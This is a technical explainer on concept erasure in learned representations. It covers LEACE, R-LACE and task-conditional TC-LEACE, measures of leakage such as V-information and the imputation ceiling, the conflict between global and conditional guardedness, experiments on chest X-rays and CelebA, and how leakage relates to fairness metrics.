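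The dependence is the same in every column, but larger samples make it easier to detect. The part of HSIC that comes from chance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size, while the part from real dependence does not. If the test does not reject independence, the remaining dependence is too weak to detect with that kernel and sample size, but an attacker with 100,000 labeled tweets might still be able to use it. The result for the original BERT vectors serves as a control, showing that the test can detect strong dependence even with 1,000 tweets.

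No probing test can rule out every possible dependence on the concept. *LEACE* points out that, in the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. Being certain that the concept is gone would therefore require a proof about the eraser.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Accuracy depends only on which class a probe considers most likely, and ignores how confident the probe is. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, instead measure leakage with V-information, a version of mutual information for a limited family $\mathcal V$ of predictors. For an altered vector $z$ and a concept $y$, it is

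$$I_{\mathcal V}(z\to y)=H(y)-\min_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(y\mid z)\big].$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the labels, which is the loss of the best constant prediction. The second term is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach. In practice, one trains a probe and subtracts its cross-entropy on new data from $H(y)$. If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. For a smaller family, it is at most the mutual information.

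In the earlier example, a number $x$ has the same mean but different variances in the two classes. The V-information is zero for logistic regression on $x$. If the probe also receives $x^2$, the V-information rises to about 0.27 bits, which is all the information $x$ contains about the class. Computing something new from a vector can therefore increase V-information, although it can never increase mutual information.

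V-information can also be zero when accuracy is high. Logistic regression extracts no V-information from the earlier coordinate with values 0, $+1$ and $-9$, although a threshold on that coordinate classifies 95% of the examples correctly. Conversely, a probe can extract some information without changing its best guess, so it makes sense to report both V-information and accuracy.

### Can a later classifier bring the concept back?

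Suppose an eraser has linearly guarded gender and someone trains a linear profession classifier on the altered vectors. The classifier's scores are linear functions of the vector, so their averages are the same for men and women. But the classifier then picks the profession with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a binary classifier's predictions leak no more than the vectors do, if leakage is measured as V-information for a particular family of probes. Each probe divides the space with a plane and assigns one class probability $\delta$ on one side and $1-\delta$ on the other. For $\delta>1/2$, the V-information is the probes' gain in accuracy over guessing the majority class, multiplied by $\log_2(\delta/(1-\delta))$.

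The proof relies on the fact that a two-label linear classifier, like a linear probe, divides the space with a plane. Guessing gender from the classifier's prediction therefore means guessing from which side of the plane the vector is on. The family of probes already includes that guess, so it can't be better than the best probe's.

On balanced data, this also limits how much the classifier's predictions can differ between the two groups. Suppose it predicts "nurse" for a share $a$ of women and a smaller share $b$ of men. Guessing "woman" whenever it predicts "nurse", and "man" otherwise, would be right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$. If no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 4 percentage points.

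LEACE does not provide this protection, because it prevents improvements in convex loss but not in accuracy. In the example with the values 0, $+1$ and $-9$, a two-label classifier could use the same threshold to identify the class almost every time.

When a linear classifier has more than two labels, its predictions can reveal a concept that linear probes cannot find in the vectors. Let the vector have two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let the class depend on whether their signs match. Both classes have mean zero, so the vector linearly guards the class. But a classifier with four labels can use the linear scores $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$, $-x_1+x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$ to give each combination of signs its own label, and the predicted label then reveals the class exactly.

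Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT vectors from *Bias in Bios*. Linear probes for gender were then at most 2 points more accurate than guessing the majority class, and ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked little about gender. But when the team trained classifiers with 2 to 64 labels specifically to reveal gender, 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover it almost completely.

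These labels did not represent professions, so the experiment shows what a classifier could reveal, not what a typical profession classifier does. The classifier and the probe trained on its predictions together form a small nonlinear network, so this leakage is another form of the nonlinear leakage that remains after linear erasure. Anyone who publishes a classifier's predictions can check for it by training a probe on them.

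### Leakage among people with the same task label

Sometimes the concept can be predicted from the task label alone. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about whether the patient has a tube without seeing the vector. He and colleagues call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is the information the vector contains about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

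Let $t=1$ if an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and $y=1$ if it shows a tube. The strength of their association is

$$\beta=P(t=1\mid y=1)-P(t=1\mid y=0).$$

Someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUC of at most

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\beta| .$$

This is the imputation ceiling. In the X-ray data, $\beta$ is about 0.77, so the ceiling is 0.886.

If a probe scores above the ceiling, the vectors must reveal more than the diagnosis does. A score below the ceiling does not rule this out, because the probe may be poor at comparing patients with different diagnoses but good at comparing those with the same one. A better test gives the probe the diagnosis and measures its AUC separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues call the weighted average of the two the conditional AUC. One should also check each value, since the average can hide leakage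 in the smaller group.

### Why global and conditional guardedness conflict

LEACE hides the concept from linear predictors across the whole dataset. But He and colleagues prove that no useful vector can also hide it from these predictors within each diagnosis when the diagnosis and the tube are associated.

Suppose the altered vector linearly guards the tube within each diagnosis. Any linear score $s$ then has the same average for patients with and without a tube, provided they have the same diagnosis. Let this average be $g_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $g_0$ for those without. The overall averages differ by

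$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid y=0]=\beta\,(g_1-g_0).$$

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta\neq0$, then $g_1=g_0$, so every linear score has the same average for patients with a collapsed lung as for those without. A vector that keeps a linear signal for the task must therefore violate global or conditional guardedness.

In the earlier small example, the vector is $(t,y)$, and each label is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. If the labels' correlation is 0.5, LEACE returns $(t-0.5y,\;0)$. The first coordinate has the same average for both values of $y$ and still contains information about $t$. But when $t=1$, that coordinate is 0.5 if $y=1$ and 1.5 if $y=-1$, so anyone who knows the task label can determine the concept from it.

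The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. He et al. prove that if the altered vector is independent of the concept but contains information about a task associated with it, the vector must also contain information about the concept among examples with the same task label. This can happen even when the task and concept are not associated. If the task label $t$ and the concept $y$ are independent coin tosses and the vector records only whether they match, the vector alone gives no information about $y$, but anyone who also knows $t$ can work out $y$.

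The right kind of guardedness depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. If a hospital shares vectors so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, it has already accepted that they can guess from the diagnosis whether a patient has a chest tube, so conditional guardedness fits better. If the concept must stay hidden even from guesses based on the task, only global guardedness is enough, and it makes the vectors somewhat less useful for the task.

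### TC-LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes the linear signal for the concept among examples with the same task label $t$. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the covariances between the vector and the concept among examples with $t=0$ and $t=1$. TC-LEACE works like LEACE, but deletes the directions of $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the direction of the overall covariance. It makes the smallest mean squared change to the vector of any affine map that removes both covariances.

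Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels for every example. Afterwards, the same map applies to every new vector without any labels. In the small example, it gives

$$(t,\;y)\;\longrightarrow\;(t,\;0.5\,t).$$

The second coordinate is now the best linear prediction of the concept from the task label. The output still covaries with the concept, but it contains no information about the concept beyond what the task label provides.

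### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 3,196 of them with a collapsed lung and 1,423 with a tube. The table gives AUCs on new patients for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| What the predictor tries to recover | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
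| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would pass two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the strongest probe given only the vector scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still predict the tube with an AUC of 0.771.

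TC-LEACE left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE, but the linear classifier lost 0.042 in AUC, compared with 0.176 under LEACE. TC-LEACE would look leakier in a test that ignored the diagnosis, because the method deliberately preserves the link between diagnosis and tube. Neural network probes could still detect the tube after either method.

About 73% of the linear classifier's loss in performance after LEACE came from comparing patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube. LEACE forces the average score to be the same with and without a tube. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so their scores have to fall relative to the others. Before erasure, the classifier recognized collapsed lungs more easily when a tube was present. After LEACE, it separated these cases from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with an AUC of only 0.614, compared with 0.808 for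 collapsed lungs without a tube.

One can estimate this cost before erasing anything. Assume that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, and that the classifier separates the task labels equally well with and without the concept. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the average scores for the two task labels, in standard deviations, then global guardedness lowers the AUC for comparing examples that have both labels with examples that have neither from

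$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)\quad\text{to}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

when $\beta$ is positive. With $\beta=0.5$, an AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.74. For the X-rays, a more general version of this formula predicted that comparisons across groups would cost 0.146 of the overall AUC, and the measured cost was 0.128.

Some of the remaining linear leakage comes from having few examples. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. To separate this effect from the theoretical conflict, He and colleagues refitted the erasers on the test vectors, but not on those used to train the probes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, logistic regression still predicted the tube after LEACE, with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 for the two diagnoses. After TC-LEACE, the AUCs were 0.502 and 0.483, so the linear signal had practically disappeared.

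### Results on 85 pairs of attributes

He and colleagues used the CelebA photographs to vary the strength of the association. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the concept, and $|\beta|$ between 0 and 0.684. For each pair, they used vectors from four general-purpose image models.

After LEACE, the average conditional AUC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained, measured as the AUC's excess over 0.5. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. With vectors from the image model CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUC of only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

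Ignoring the task label made little difference for most pairs. On average, the probes that saw only the vector had an AUC 0.003 higher than the conditional AUC. The gap grew with the strength of the association, but it was only 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

TC-LEACE also helped mainly when the association was strong. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss from comparisons across groups. Among the third with the weakest, it increased this loss slightly, probably because it deletes two directions where LEACE deletes one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, and the only realistic medical test involves a single pair.

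### Leakage and harm

A probe measures what someone could learn from the vectors, while fairness metrics describe how a particular classifier treats people. Demographic parity requires the classifier to predict each label equally often for both groups. The true-positive-rate gap, reported earlier for several erasers, is the difference between groups in how often a classifier correctly identifies a label.

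If the vectors are independent of the group, any classifier that uses only them satisfies demographic parity, but it can still have a large true-positive-rate gap. In an earlier example, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have a task label. A code hides the group by being 1 for those in the first group who have the label and those in the second who do not. A classifier that predicts the label whenever the code is 1 identifies everyone with the label in the first group and no one with it in the second.

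A perfect classifier, by contrast, has a true-positive-rate gap of zero, but it predicts the label for 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the group can be guessed from its predictions with 80% accuracy. Global guardedness is a linear form of demographic parity, and conditional guardedness is a linear form of equal error rates.

The experiments also show that fairness can change while leakage stays the same. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier after LEACE, the true-positive-rate gap nearly doubled. The original and refitted classifiers used the same altered vectors, so the leakage was identical.

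Simai and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered the states of a language model. They measured how accurately new probes could recover toxicity, and how differently a topic classifier treated toxic and non-toxic prompts:

| Method | Toxicity recovered by new probes | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.195 |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 0.194 |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 0.121 |
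| MiMiC | 71.3% | 0.160 |

Mean matching, which gives the two groups the same average, leaked far more than MiMiC but had a smaller gap. Activation addition increased leakage and left the gap almost unchanged. Leakage and the gap can also improve together, as they did when Akbari and colleagues used nonlinear erasure to remove race from the DIAL sentiment data.

Association tests such as WEAT measure how strongly groups of words are associated in the vectors, and these associations can weaken while the concept remains predictable. In the kernel experiments on GloVe, erasure halved one stereotyped association, but a neural network could still predict gender almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues cite several studies that found only a weak or inconsistent correlation between bias in vectors and bias in a classifier's predictions. To find out whether a classifier is fair, one has to test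 it on the task it will perform.

### What each result allows one to say

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe is at chance on the fitting data | The eraser did what its formula promises | Any leakage on new data |
| A linear probe is at chance on new data | That probe, with that much training data, finds no usable signal | Nonlinear leakage, and leakage among examples with the same task label |
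| The strongest of several nonlinear probes is at chance on new data | None of the tested probes can recover the concept | Stronger probes, more training data, and leakage to someone who knows the task label |
| A new probe beats guessing by more than chance explains | The vectors still reveal the concept | Whether they reveal more than the task label does |
| V-information is zero for a family of probes | No probe in the family has a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess | Gains in accuracy, and probes outside the family |
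| A permutation test does not reject independence | Any dependence is too weak for this kernel and sample size to detect | Weaker dependence that a larger sample would reveal |
| A probe scores above the imputation ceiling | The vectors reveal more than the task label does | How much more |
| A probe scores below the imputation ceiling | Nothing about conditional leakage | Whether the vectors reveal the concept among examples with the same task label |
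| Probes that know the task label are at chance within each label | The tested probes learn nothing beyond the task label | Guesses based on the task label itself, and stronger probes |
| The true-positive-rate gap is smaller | This classifier's rates of correct identification differ less between the groups | Whether the concept is still predictable, and how another classifier would behave |
| An association test shows a weaker association | The chosen words are less strongly associated | Whether the concept is still predictable, and whether a classifier is fair |
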